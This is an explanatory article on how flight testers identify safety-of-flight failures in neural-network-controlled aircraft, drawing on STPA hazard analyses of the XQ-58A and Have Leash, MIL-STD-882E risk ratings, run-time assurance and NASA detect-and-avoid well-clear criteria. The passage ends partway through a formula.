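# Safety-of-flight failures in autonomous aircraft testing, and when unsafe behaviour that has harmed no one calls for a retest

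## What flight testers count as a failure before any harm is done

Flight testers fly an aircraft under planned, recorded conditions to learn how it behaves before anyone depends on it. When the aircraft is autonomous, they are mostly testing the agent, the software that decides how it flies. The agent is often a neural network trained in simulation. Armed forces, space agencies and delivery companies run such tests. Testers judge an agent partly on whether it does its job and partly on safety of flight, meaning that the aircraft can fly without unacceptable risk to people, itself or other aircraft. A safety-of-flight failure is behaviour in a test that breaches a safety criterion, whether or not it caused harm. After a failure, the team normally corrects the software and flies again, a cycle testers call fly-fix-fly.

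An aircraft can fail a test and still land undamaged, as a hypothetical flight shows. An uncrewed jet controlled by a neural network is flying towards the edge of its assigned airspace at 400 knots, with a crewed jet 3,000 feet to one side. The plan is for the uncrewed jet to turn back and come no closer than 1.5 nautical miles to the boundary. It starts the turn four seconds late, covering about 0.44 of a nautical mile in that time, so it comes within roughly 1.1 nautical miles of the edge. Coming out of the turn, it swerves towards the crewed jet. A pilot on the ground takes over, the two aircraft come no closer than 1,900 feet to each other, and both land normally.

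A test team would fail this flight because the agent did very little to make it end safely. The boundary happened to be far enough away that a four-second delay did no harm. The crewed jet was 3,000 feet away, and the swerve closed 1,100 feet of that distance. If the two aircraft had started 1,000 feet apart, the same swerve would have ended in a collision. The team is flying to find out how the agent will decide on later flights, which may not have as much room to spare.

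### Losses, hazards and safety criteria

A team can fairly fail a flight that caused no harm only if it wrote down beforehand what it wanted to prevent. Safety engineers distinguish a loss, which is the harm itself (an injury, a destroyed aircraft, a collision), from a hazard, which is a system state that can lead to a loss. Flying too close to another aircraft is a hazard. So is flying too near the edge of the assigned airspace, because staying inside it, known as containment, keeps the aircraft away from people and traffic not involved in the test.

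In *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator Test*, McCafferty and Bumgardner describe preparations for flying a remotely piloted 1:8.5 scale model of an Airbus A320, refitted with six electric motors. The model had no learning agent on board, but the same reasoning applies to aircraft that do. STPA, or Systems Theoretic Process Analysis, is a method from Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that treats safety as a problem of control as well as of broken parts. The team first identified four losses: injury or death, damage to the aircraft, damage to infrastructure, and loss of the mission or its data. It then listed hazards that included loss of controlled flight, fire, and an aircraft that "violates minimum separation distance or boundary". Because the list treats coming too close as a hazard, testers can identify a failure before there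 is a crash.

The next step is to turn each hazard into a rule. For this hazard, the aircraft had to keep a minimum distance from people, other aircraft, airspace boundaries and other objects. Once a team puts a number on such a rule, a flight can pass or fail it. In civil airspace the usual rule is to stay "well clear", which means keeping a defined separation in time and distance far larger than a collision distance. A team can also set a criterion for timing, because STPA's unsafe control actions (commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context) include commands that come too late.

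The method also helps testers avoid failing an agent for the wrong reasons. McCafferty and Bumgardner explain that if analysts cannot trace a hazard to any loss, either it is not a hazard or the list of losses is incomplete. An agent that wallows through a turn at high altitude, with nothing near it, may be flying badly, but this is a quality problem rather than a safety-of-flight failure unless the team can name a loss that the wallowing could lead to. The possible losses depend on whether there are people in nearby aircraft. The scale-model team traced too little separation in flight to damage and lost data but not to injury, which a team flying alongside a crewed jet would have to include.

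When a programme counts lost data as a loss, every flight that a crew cuts short adds to the losses it has formally said it wants to avoid. This gives a team under pressure to collect data a reason to let a doubtful manoeuvre continue. Flight testers deal with this by making as many decisions about when to stop as they can on the ground.

### Limits, safety pilots and automatic protection

A flight test is made up of test points, each a planned condition or manoeuvre that the team flies and judges. The turn near the boundary was a test point. Each test point that carries risk has an abort limit, a value at which the crew must stop. Suppose the invented flight had abort limits of 1 nautical mile from the boundary and 2,000 feet from the crewed jet. The late turn never reached the boundary limit, so nobody had to stop it, but it failed because passing required staying at least 1.5 miles from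 the boundary. The swerve did reach its limit. The pilot acted at 2,000 feet, but the aircraft closed another 100 feet before it responded. Because of such delays, the team has to set each abort limit well short of the value at which damage could occur.

That pilot was a safety pilot, a person on board or on the ground who can take control from the agent at any time. Many programmes add a safety trip, an automatic function that disconnects the agent when the aircraft reaches a set limit. Run-time assurance is separate software that checks the agent's commands in flight and overrides or alters the unsafe ones, so the agent can keep flying. On the invented flight, a trip set at 2,000 feet would have disconnected the agent sooner than the safety pilot did. Run-time assurance might have blocked the roll towards the crewed jet before the gap began to shrink.

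Run-time assurance makes scoring harder because, when this protection works, the recorded flight path looks clean. A team that judged by the path alone would pass an agent that had just tried to steer into another aircraft, so the team has to record the agent's commands as well. Each intervention then counts in favour of the protection and against the agent. If the protection will always be on board, a team can reasonably argue for more leniency and judge only whether the agent and protection together stay within limits. That argument holds only as far as someone has tested the protection on its own. It also weakens as the agent relies on the protection more often, because each intervention is another occasion on which the protection has to work.

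The US Air Force's X-62A, a converted F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft, depends on this sort of layering. *The AI Test Force*, an article by Prince in the service's own magazine, quotes Colonel James Valpiani, then commandant of the Air Force Test Pilot School, as saying that testers could fly very immature software that might perform poorly without really putting the aircraft or its crew at risk. His school operates the X-62A, so his remark explains the purpose of the layering and is not an independent finding about how well it works. He also said that the school requires an agent to follow the same rules that human pilots hold themselves to. By that standard, a swerve beside another jet is a failure for the same reason it would be if a student pilot did it.

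Testers also limit risk by working from easy test points to hard ones. They start in simulation, move to flights with wide spacing and plenty of height, and close the distances only when each result has matched its prediction. For the invented flight, that would have meant turns 5 miles from the boundary before turns at 1.5, and solo flights before any with a crewed jet nearby. The method relies on behaviour changing gradually, so that good results at 5 miles and at 3 help predict behaviour at 2.

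Neural networks make that assumption less reliable. Valpiani told Prince that a machine-learning algorithm asked to do the same thing twice can produce two different outcomes. If he is right, a clean repeat of the failed turn proves less than it would for a conventional autopilot, and testers need statistics to decide how many clean flights a retest requires. Retraining a network to turn sooner may also change how it behaves near other aircraft, because the same internal weights govern both behaviours. Testers therefore run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests after a change to show that it hasn't broken anything that worked before.

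Testers openly acknowledge that this caution has drawbacks. Lieutenant Colonel Michael Pacini, who commanded a flight test squadron at Edwards Air Force Base in California, told Prince that operational crews would carry all the risk if there were no testing, but would never get the aircraft if testing were endless. Stopping for every imperfection delays the aircraft, so a team needs some way to tell a hazard that justifies stopping from one it can accept.

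### Rating a hazard under MIL-STD-882E

For US military programmes, that method is MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's standard practice for system safety. Edition E dates from 2012, and *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a page on the defence procurement reference site AcqNotes, gives 27 September 2023 as the date of the current text. Under the standard, analysts rate each hazard on the severity and probability of the mishap that could follow from it. Severity is defined by what a hazard "could result in", so the severity rating does not depend on what happened on the last flight.

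The four severity categories are catastrophic (1), critical (2), marginal (3) and negligible (4). The probability levels are frequent (A), probable (B), occasional (C), remote (D) and improbable (E), with F for hazards the programme has eliminated. The number and letter together form a risk assessment code, and a matrix assigns each code to one of four risk levels.

| Level of risk | Codes that fall in it |
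|---|---|
| High | 1A, 1B, 1C, 2A, 2B |
| Serious | 1D, 2C, 3A, 3B |
| Medium | 1E, 2D, 2E, 3C, 3D, 3E, 4A, 4B |
| Low | 4C, 4D, 4E |

The hazard in the invented flight is too little separation from a crewed jet. It could lead to a mid-air collision that kills the other pilot, and a possible death puts the hazard in the catastrophic category. Before the flight, the team might have judged a collision unlikely but possible during the aircraft's life, which is roughly what "remote" means. A catastrophic hazard with a remote probability has the code 1D, which is rated Serious in the matrix.

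After the flight, the severity is unchanged but the probability is open to question, because the team has watched an agent turn towards a crewed jet for no reason that anyone can explain. If the team decides that a collision is likely to happen at some point in the aircraft's life, the probability level becomes occasional, the code becomes 1C and the risk rises a grade to High, even though the flight hurt nobody. Good behaviour lowers the risk slowly and never to Low, because a catastrophic hazard carries a Medium risk even at the lowest probability, code 1E. The team can take the hazard off the matrix only by eliminating it, for example by keeping crewed aircraft out of the area.

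A risk's rating determines who must accept it. Defense Department policy has for years reserved Serious risks for an official at the level of program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes and ranks above their individual managers (the department began to rename these posts in late 2025). The program manager can accept Medium and Low risks, while High risks go to a more senior official. The standard, as reproduced in AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document*, requires formal concurrence from the user representative, who speaks for the people who will operate the system, before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk. Since March 2007 the department has required risks to be accepted before people, equipment or the environment are exposed to them, including in a test flight. The risk-acceptance briefing *MIL-STD-882E* (2012) accordingly treats "test or demonstration" separately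 from fielding.

The weak part of the scheme is the probability rating, because a neural network that engineers retrained last week has no accident rates to base it on, as an established aircraft does. Without such data, analysts following the standard rely on its wording for each probability level. Two careful teams could then rate the same swerve differently, one as remote and the other as occasional, which would change which official has to sign. The standard partly addresses this problem with separate criteria for software, which take account of how much control the software has over the hardware.

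STPA avoids the difficulty by leaving probability out when it identifies hazards and treating a hazard as a state to prevent. Decision-makers still have to rank hazards, and an MIT thesis, *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021), proposes a matrix that replaces probability with the effectiveness of the mitigations. This is practical because a team can test whether a safety trip works much more easily than it can estimate how often an agent will swerve. But an agent that sets off an excellent safety trip on every flight could then get a good rating. The thesis's matrix remains a proposal, and the 882E matrix is still the official tool.

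### Written triggers for stopping and retesting

A programme uses risk ratings to determine who must accept a hazard, but it relies on other rules to decide when to stop flying.

Under a rule at the Air Force Test Center, which manages the service's flight testing from Edwards, a team stops a line of testing when a result departs from the prediction in a way that bears on safety, and does not resume until it understands why. The principle is common across the profession. No one has to show that the aircraft came close to a loss. If simulation predicted that the agent would begin its turn within half a second and it took four seconds longer, that difference is enough to stop the testing. The team used the same simulation to choose its abort limits, rate its hazards and decide which test point was safe to fly next, so an unexplained error in it casts doubt on all of those decisions.

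A deficiency report works on a longer timescale. This formal record of a fault stays open until the programme corrects the fault or an official accepts it. In US military programmes the most serious class, Category I, includes faults that may cause death, severe injury or major damage if left uncorrected. It also includes faults that badly restrict combat readiness, so not every Category I report concerns safety. Safety faults are again classed by what they may cause, so the swerve would be a strong candidate for Category I although neither aircraft was damaged. The late turn is harder to place, and a team might put it in Category II, for lesser faults, unless it could show that the same delay would matter closer to the boundary. The Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation* (2020), an instruction that the Air Force publishes with its own supplement, gives general policy on how the services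 test.

The best-known written requirement to retest after a change is in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). Section 3 covers systems that have completed initial operational test and evaluation, the realistic trials late in development. Any further change to such a system must undergo appropriate testing to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". Testers must use the best means available, with automated tools such as simulation wherever feasible, and must look for new operating states, or new conditions the system can be in. Each new or revised state needs its own additional tests. A change in how the system moves between states may require the whole system to repeat operational testing. This amounts to regression testing, though the 2023 text does not use the term.

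The directive governs weapon systems and expressly excludes unarmed platforms, autonomous or not, so it doesn't cover a civil delivery drone, a NASA research aircraft or an unarmed military drone. Its retest clause applies only after initial operational testing, and an agent that is still learning to turn on time is usually years away from that stage. For earlier stages, the directive calls more generally for rigorous and realistic testing, including analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior". The test organisation's own safety rules are much more likely than the directive to ground an aircraft after a bad test point.

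The directive bears on fly-fix-fly in another way. Before the military fields an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval, officials must verify that tests have shown engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. But a new version needs another senior review if its algorithms differ so much from the approved ones that they fall outside the original approval. The directive sets no numerical threshold for how much retraining would require that review.

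This version has been in force since 25 January 2023, when it replaced a directive that Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). It may soon be replaced too. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered a rewrite within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The Arizona senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to ask what would protect service members if the revision compressed testing. The deadline passed on 3 September 2026, and press coverage up to early October reported no published replacement, so the 2023 wording is still the one to use. It is not known whether the rewrite will keep the retest clause.

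### A term with no single official meaning

Testers often speak of safety of flight, but "safety-of-flight failure" has no single official meaning across military, NASA and civil testing. The closest term the directive defines is "failure", which covers any "actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality" and a system's inability to perform as intended or designed. This definition does not require harm and is broad enough to include a turn made four seconds late. However, the Department of Defense wrote it with weapons in mind. The same entry explains that minimizing failure means reducing unintended engagements, the use of force against the wrong people or objects, to an acceptable level. A drone that strays towards a crewed jet without firing anything fits the opening words of the definition, although such a case has little to do with its purpose.

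The directive also sets no minimum level of performance that an agent must show before testing moves on. Instead, it makes the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing the development of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. In practice, each test team has to decide for itself how late is too late, how near is too near, and how many good flights cancel a bad one. A team can hold the agent to these limits if it sets them before the flight, rather than after both aircraft have landed safely and it already knows the result.

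## Hazard analysis before the XQ-58A drone flew under neural networks

On 25 July 2023, neural networks flew an XQ-58A Valkyrie, an uncrewed US Air Force jet, for about three hours. The flight was over offshore ranges in the Gulf of Mexico, according to TWZ's *XQ-58 Valkyrie Solves Air Combat Challenge Problem While Under AI Control*. Engineers had trained the networks by deep reinforcement learning, in which a network learns through trial and error to choose the actions that earn the most reward. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, by Bowers and Thomas, describes this as the first flight test in which machine-learning agents controlled a drone from Group 5, the largest class of US military drones.

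Before neural networks flew the XQ-58A, MIT and the 40th Flight Test Squadron, which tests autonomous aircraft at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for ways the test could become unsafe. They had good reasons not to rely on the networks' training. It is hard to explain why a neural network acts as it does, and these networks had learned in simulation but now had to fly a real aircraft. Separate programmes had also developed the aircraft and the networks before they were combined.

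The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft* lists the preparation for the flight as millions of hours of simulation, flights on the X-62A, ground tests, and hardware-in-the-loop tests, which connect real aircraft equipment to a simulated flight. Despite this preparation, the analysts treated the agent as a black box that could do anything at any time, and asked whether the protection around it could handle every situation that might result. They therefore did not have to predict what the neural network would do.

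The hazard analysis took three sessions. The team spent four days on training and on the aircraft alone, five days on the aircraft with the agents added, and two days on the agents in greater detail.

### Four steps and four kinds of unsafe command

STPA has four steps. Analysts first list the losses, the hazards and the rules for avoiding them, as the scale-model team did. They then draw a control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom, and what information comes back. Third, they check the commands for unsafe control actions. Finally, they work out loss scenarios, which explain why a person or software might give an unsafe command.

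Each controller in the diagram, human or software, has a process model, which is its picture of what is going on, and a rule for deciding what to do. An unsafe command can come from a bad rule or from a sensible rule applied to a false picture. Analysts have to look for both, because rewriting the rule won't help if the information it uses is wrong.

A command can be unsafe in four ways. The table shows them for a command to abort a landing and climb away.

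| How the command is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| It is missing when the aircraft needs it | No abort, although a vehicle is blocking the runway |
| The controller gives it when it should not | An abort with too little fuel left for another approach |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | An abort after the aircraft has slowed too much to take off again |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | A climb that ends before the aircraft is clear of obstacles |

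Analysts write each unsafe control action in a fixed five-part format. *Introduction to STPA in a Test Hazard Management Context*, a talk given to flight testers, lists the parts as the controller, the type of error, the command, the context and the hazard. The context determines whether the command is unsafe. Pushing the nose down is dangerous near the ground, but so is failing to push it down when the aircraft is about to stall.

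The types can overlap. McCafferty and Bumgardner, who applied STPA to the scale-model A320, point out that lowering the landing gear too late has the same effect as not lowering it at all. They advise teams to focus more on recording the problem than on categorizing it, unless the category would change the remedy.

### An aborted landing with too little fuel

Bowers and Thomas explain the method with a hypothetical example involving the X-47B, a Navy drone designed to operate from aircraft carriers alongside crewed aircraft. The drone is coming in to land with little fuel left when its software orders a waveoff, the naval term for an aborted landing. It may not have enough fuel for another attempt.

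The software is programmed to abort a landing immediately if the crosswind is too strong. It has no measurement of the crosswind at the landing site, so it treats a large sideslip (the sideways angle at which air meets the nose), measured while the aircraft is still high up, as a sign of a strong crosswind on the ground. The wind near the surface may be much weaker, in which case the software has abandoned a landing that would have been safe.

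A remote operator could still save the aircraft by commanding it to land regardless. But the operator knows that fuel is low, has a report from the ground that the crosswind is acceptable, and expects the aircraft to land. The operator's display doesn't show that the software has classified the crosswind as unacceptable, because the designers considered a crosswind reading redundant, so the abort comes without warning. The operator's natural response is to request another landing. The software will abort that one for the same reason, and the operator may not override it until very little fuel is left.

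An analyst who checked each part for faults would find none, because the sensor measured sideslip correctly, the software followed its rule, and the operator acted sensibly on the information available. STPA reveals the problem because it has the analyst compare the software's estimate of the wind with the operator's and work out what each would do next.

It also gives the designers several ways to intervene. They could measure the crosswind at the landing site, have the software wait for a reading at lower altitude before it decides, or warn the operator before an abort. They could also change the software's priorities when fuel is low, since a crosswind may drop but the aircraft cannot regain fuel. Telling operators to be more careful would not resolve the disagreement.

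### Three layers of protection on the XQ-58A

The agents on the XQ-58A commanded roll rate, throttle and load factor, the force in multiples of gravity that a turn or pull-up puts on the aircraft. Three layers of protection guarded against those commands causing an accident.

The aircraft provided the first layer of protection. Command limiters kept each of the agent's commands between a set minimum and maximum. A safety trip disconnected the agent if the aircraft went outside its speed or altitude limits. Automation then levelled the wings and nose, steadied the aircraft at its current speed and gave control to the remote pilot.

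The second layer was on the agent's side. Engineers had trained the agents in simulation to stay within limits, and a duplicate safety trip switched an agent off if it exceeded them. The third layer was test procedures. The remote pilot acted as safety pilot and followed set limits for when to abort. Before flying, the team briefed everyone on unsafe things the agent might do.

Several people shared this work. A test conductor started and stopped test points and kept the aircraft away from weather and other traffic. An autonomy operator, separate from the remote pilot, managed the agent. A chase pilot flew nearby in another aircraft and reported by radio. A photograph released by the Air Force Research Laboratory shows a crewed F-15E from the squadron flying in formation with an XQ-58A under the agents' control. A sudden turn by an agent could therefore have put the F-15E's crew at risk.

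The control diagram in the presentation lists airspeed, altitude, load factor, and roll and pitch angles as what the automatic protections monitored. It does not list distance from another aircraft or from the edge of the range. Going by the diagram, the team relied on the agent's training and on people to keep the drone away from other aircraft and inside the range. An agent could have turned towards the chase aircraft at an acceptable speed and altitude without triggering any of these protections, so the briefings and the remote pilot's abort limits were important safeguards.

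### Gaps in the protection

The analysis showed that the command limiters were too simple. They checked the size of each command separately, so they could not block a dangerous combination of individually acceptable commands. Many aircraft, for example, can withstand less load while rolling than in a straight pull-up, so an agent could overstress the aircraft by commanding a permitted roll rate and a permitted load factor together.

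The limiters also took no account of earlier commands. If the limit on roll rate is 60 degrees a second, an agent can roll left at 20, right at 30, left at 40 and right at 50 without exceeding it, but each roll is faster than the last and the aircraft is heading out of control. A tester would call this a safety-of-flight failure well before the rate reached 60. Bowers and Thomas recommended adding a mechanism that prevents unsafe manoeuvres. Run-time assurance is one candidate.

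Another problem was that the team could not easily change the safety trip's altitude and airspeed limits. Testers would ordinarily want to test such a device at a harmless setting. If the real minimum altitude were 3,000 feet, for example, they could set the trip to 10,000 feet, descend through that height and check that it disconnected the agent. On the XQ-58A they could test it only by taking the aircraft to its real limits, and so into the conditions the trip was supposed to prevent.

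Having a trip that nobody has tested in flight is a weak reason to be lenient towards an agent. Engineers can check much of the trip's logic on the ground, but a flight test would also show how far the aircraft travels past the limit before the remote pilot has control. Bowers and Thomas recommended making limits adjustable and involving testers early in the design, when someone could still have asked for an adjustable trip.

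The last gap was that the remote pilot could not always tell whether the agent was in control. The pilot's display showed whether "autonomy mode" was on, but even in that mode the agent had to request control and the aircraft's computer had to approve the request. The pilot also had no direct indication of what the agent was doing.

A pilot who did not know whether the agent was in control could wait for it to correct a drift when it was not flying the aircraft. The pilot might also see an odd manoeuvre and be unsure whether to disconnect the agent or look for a fault in the aircraft. The recommendation was to give the remote pilot an unambiguous indication of the agent's status. McCafferty and Bumgardner found nearly the same fault on their scale model, where one indicator showed that the guidance software was healthy and able to take control, but not whether it had taken control.

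### Why late findings led to workarounds

The XQ-58A team did its hazard analysis after the design was fixed. Bowers and Thomas write that some problems therefore needed "band-aids", and that the team could reduce the risks by adding or changing test procedures, although this tended to be heavy-handed. In the Dutch work on the scale model, for example, the indicator did not show who was in control, so the procedure required the operator to begin each handover in manual mode and expect the software not to take over. The Dutch team also wanted a second operator to watch the mode, and a tone to sound if control returned to the human.

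Procedures like these can work, but they take up the crew's attention. A better indicator would give the same information without anyone having to remember a rule. Procedures can also reduce the amount of test data collected. If the limiters cannot stop a growing oscillation, a cautious team might tell the remote pilot to disconnect the agent at the second reversal of roll. The team would then lose some test points in which the agent would have settled down.

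Bowers and Thomas judged the three-layer protection "effective but imperfect", but Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, said in the laboratory's release that the mission had "proved out" the multi-layer safety framework. Neither account includes figures for how often a safety trip or the remote pilot disconnected an agent, so the three-hour flight may have been safe because the protection worked or because the agents hardly needed it. The flight did not close the gaps that the analysts had found, and those gaps would still matter for the next agent on the same aircraft.

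### Measurable criteria for flying near a crewed aircraft

A year earlier, another Air Force group had done such an analysis before anyone built the system. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) covers a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash. A neural network would fly a wingman aircraft up to a crewed lead aircraft and join it in formation, while run-time assurance protected against collisions and against leaving the assigned airspace. The wingman would be either the X-62A or a converted Learjet, with a safety pilot on board. The paper reports no flight results.

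Starting early helped Hobbs and colleagues catch a problem relevant to the XQ-58A. While working through the control diagram, they saw that it needed more feedback, so they added signals telling the pilot and test engineer what state the network was in, what it planned to do, and whether the network or the pilot was in control. The XQ-58A's remote pilot lacked an equivalent signal, and adding one to a diagram takes almost no work.

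The study also turned good conduct near a crew into conditions that a computer can check. It calls them soft safety constraints.

| Subject | When it applies | What the wingman should do |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | Within 500 feet horizontally | Keep its nose at least 50 feet behind the lead's tail, and stay behind a line drawn through the lead's wings |
| Height | Within 500 feet horizontally | Stay at or below the lead's altitude, so the safety pilot can see it |
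| Smooth flight | Between 100 and 300 feet | Close steadily at less than 10 feet per second, with as few abrupt turns, accelerations or climbs towards the lead as possible |
| Jet wash | Throughout | Stay at least 50 feet from the lead's path over the past 60 seconds |

The separation rule comes with a formula for the gap between the lead's tail and the wingman's nose:

gap = R cos θ − L − F

R is the horizontal distance between the two aircraft's reference points. The angle θ is zero when the wingman is directly behind the lead and 90 degrees when it is level with the lead's wings. L is the distance from the lead's reference point to its tail, and F is the distance from the wingman's reference point to its nose. Hobbs and colleagues set F at 25 feet for both the F-16 and the Learjet, and the same value is reasonable for L if the lead is of similar size.

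For a wingman 150 feet away at an angle of 45 degrees, the first term is 106 feet. Subtracting the two lengths leaves a gap of 56 feet, so the wingman passes. If it slides forward to 60 degrees at the same distance, the first term drops to 75 feet and the gap to 25 feet, which breaks the rule even though the wingman is no closer to the lead. The lead's pilot would now find it harder to avoid the wingman if it turned the wrong way, and a tester can record the breach without waiting to see whether it turns.

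Jet wash is the turbulent air behind an engine. At 400 knots, an aircraft leaves a trail of it about 6.7 nautical miles long in 60 seconds. A wingman directly behind the lead at the same height could satisfy the separation rule and still be in this trail, so it has to move to one side or drop lower. The wingman at 45 degrees is about 106 feet to the side, outside the trail. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that a trail of fixed width oversimplifies jet wash.

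Under the smooth-flight rule, a wingman takes at least 20 seconds to close from 300 feet to 100, which gives both crews time to react. The rule needs more work before a team can use it to score a flight. Its wording covers climbs towards the lead, but the study's formula measures only horizontal speed and would miss a purely vertical move towards the lead. The study also gives no numerical threshold for "abrupt".

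These constraints are soft because the risk depends partly on how long the wingman breaks them. Crossing the jet wash quickly may do no harm, but staying in it can wear out the aircraft or cause a loss of control. Losing sight of the lead for a few seconds can also be safe in some circumstances. The study gives no time limits, so a team that wanted to pass or fail an agent on these rules would have to set its own.

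In the planned test, the agent would be penalised during training for breaking the rules, but the run-time assurance would not enforce them. The safety pilot would watch for breaches and decide whether to take over, and the study requires that the pilot be told that the software does not protect against them. This arrangement is defensible because a pilot can judge whether a brief breach matters. However, two pilots might treat the same breach differently, which is a good reason to score the recorded flight path separately from the decision to intervene.

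The collision rule, by contrast, is a hard limit, but Hobbs and colleagues point out that an aircraft can obey it now and still be unsafe. A wingman may be exactly at the minimum distance but closing too fast for any manoeuvre to prevent a collision. A tester who waited for the wingman to break the distance rule would be too late, and the agent would have made its error several seconds earlier.

The study also covers the people on board. A safety pilot who is distracted or loses sight of the lead may take over too late. One who doesn't know the limits well may take over too early, which Hobbs and colleagues also count as an unsafe control action because the flight then fails to complete its planned operations. They recommend stopping the test if the pilot has lost sight of the lead for too long, and briefing the limits before every test. They also recommend checking, before the agent takes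 control, that the wingman is far enough from the lead and from the boundary for the protection to work.

They had more difficulty with unpredictability. Their list of dangerous situations includes a wingman that manoeuvres in a way the lead's pilot does not expect, and one that forces the lead to change course. They link both to lost separation and to leaving the allowed airspace, but give neither a measurable threshold. The smooth-flight rule comes closest, but an agent could obey it and still make slow turns that nobody expected.

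### What the method costs and what it misses

In test hazard analysis, flight test teams fill in a worksheet for each hazard with its causes, its effects and the steps that will reduce the risk. According to *Introduction to STPA in a Test Hazard Management Context*, teams usually find the hazards by gathering experts to imagine what could go wrong, or by copying the worksheets from an earlier programme and revising them. The hazards they find depend on who attends and on how similar the earlier aircraft was. This is a serious weakness for a jet flown by a neural network, because such jets have few predecessors.

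McCafferty and Bumgardner compared the two approaches on the scale model. An ordinary worksheet ends with the harmful effect, while STPA begins with it, and they say this order keeps a team from using the analysis to justify a plan it has already made. They also found that setting probability aside led team members to stop saying that an operator would never do something and start considering the circumstances in which an operator might.

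They examined 33 control actions and identified 73 ways these could be unsafe. One was raising the flaps at low speed, which could cause a loss of control. An operator might do this because the display showed the wrong airspeed or did not mark the stall speed. The remedies were for the crew to learn the stall speed, cross-check the instruments and say each action aloud before taking it. As with the XQ-58A, the design was largely fixed, so most of the remedies were procedural, although the team could still influence the operators' displays.

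Some of the benefit came from drawing the diagram. The team had assumed that the "Datalink Management Unit" controlled something, until the engineers explained that it was a network switch. Team members were also sure that a roll command did not move the flaps. The engineer who had programmed the controller then acknowledged that the command was in the code but disabled. These corrections were useful even where they revealed no new hazard, because a test team that misunderstands how its aircraft works may misjudge what it sees in flight.

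McCafferty and Bumgardner needed 10 to 15 hours of reading and tutorials before they felt comfortable with the method, and the analysis took significantly longer than an ordinary one. Sulaman et al., in *Hazard Analysis Using STPA*, reported a "moderate level of effort" for a study of a collision avoidance system that identified 14 inadequate commands or events. Bowers and Thomas recommend at least five days for a detailed analysis, preferably in person, with operators and system experts present. That is a modest amount of time for a programme about to fly an expensive jet near a crewed one, but a small drone company that changes its software every week would find it harder to spare.

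The Dutch comparison is useful but limited. The researchers were learning STPA as they went, and they did not have separate teams analyse the same aircraft with different methods. They left out component failures, partly because an earlier analysis had covered them. Their analysis led to a discussion of battery capacity, but the engineers still had to do calculations and tests to find out whether the chosen batteries were suitable.

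In *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*, Thomas and Van Houdt (2024) report more favourable evidence from a larger trial. About 20 specialists from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with others from NASA and from European, Brazilian and international aviation bodies, applied STPA to real systems that had already been through standard safety assessments, and found flaws that independent teams had overlooked. The organisers then compared the results with safety problems that had come up in service but that neither group had known about.

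Those results deserve some caution because they came from surveys and evaluations by the participants, and the trial did not cover a full certification project. John Thomas, who led the evaluation, is also not an outsider, since he co-wrote the STPA handbook and the XQ-58A presentation. According to the report, there are practical obstacles too. A team typically needs an experienced facilitator, and the FAA had no guidance for companies that wanted to submit an STPA-based analysis. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* addresses a narrower question and also favours STPA, rating it above functional hazard analysis, which starts from the ways each function of a system could fail.

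No one can be sure that an STPA list is complete. *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, a 2014 post to a mailing list for system-safety specialists, describes how Daniel Jackson re-examined a published STPA example in 2010 using Alloy, a language for modelling and checking software designs, and found things that the STPA had missed. Jan Sanders, a member of the writer's group, then applied another method and found things that Jackson seemed to have missed. McCafferty and Bumgardner added two hazards to their list during later rounds of analysis. If an agent does something dangerous in flight that is not on the list, the team should not fly that test point again until it has added the behaviour and worked out which protection would have stopped it.

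## NASA's detect-and-avoid flight tests and the minimum distance from other aircraft

Hobbs and colleagues could let a wingman fly within 50 feet of another aircraft because both crews had planned to fly together. Aircraft that only share airspace need far more room. US flight rules require pilots to see and avoid other traffic and to stay well clear of it, but they give no distance, because pilots were expected to judge it by eye. A drone has nobody on board to look, so it carries a detect-and-avoid system, which tracks nearby aircraft, predicts which will come too close, and alerts a remote pilot or manoeuvres by itself. Johnson, Mueller and Santiago (2015) pointed out in *Characteristics of a Well Clear Definition and Alerting Criteria* that such a system needs a numerical definition of well clear.

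Special Committee 228 of RTCA, a US body that writes technical standards for aviation, published DO-365, the minimum operational performance standards for detect-and-avoid systems, in May 2017. NASA helped to inform and check those standards in a project on bringing uncrewed aircraft into shared airspace, in which it deliberately flew a drone towards other aircraft. A remote pilot usually decided how to respond to each alert, so the tests measured how the pilot and the software performed together.

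### Losing well clear long before a collision

NASA treats two aircraft as well clear of each other if a set of distances and times stays outside fixed thresholds. In the first phase of the standard, two aircraft en route lose well clear when three things are true at once:

- they are within 35 seconds of each other by a measure called modified tau, or are already within 4,000 feet horizontally
- on their present courses they would pass within 4,000 feet of each other horizontally
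- they are within 450 feet of each other in height.

Well clear is lost only when all three conditions are true. An aircraft 3 nautical miles ahead that will pass a mile to one side does not cause a loss, however fast it is approaching. If it then turns towards the drone, the predicted miss distance shrinks and well clear can be lost immediately.

Modified tau estimates the time left before the aircraft come close:

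modified tau = (DMOD² − r²) / (r × range rate)

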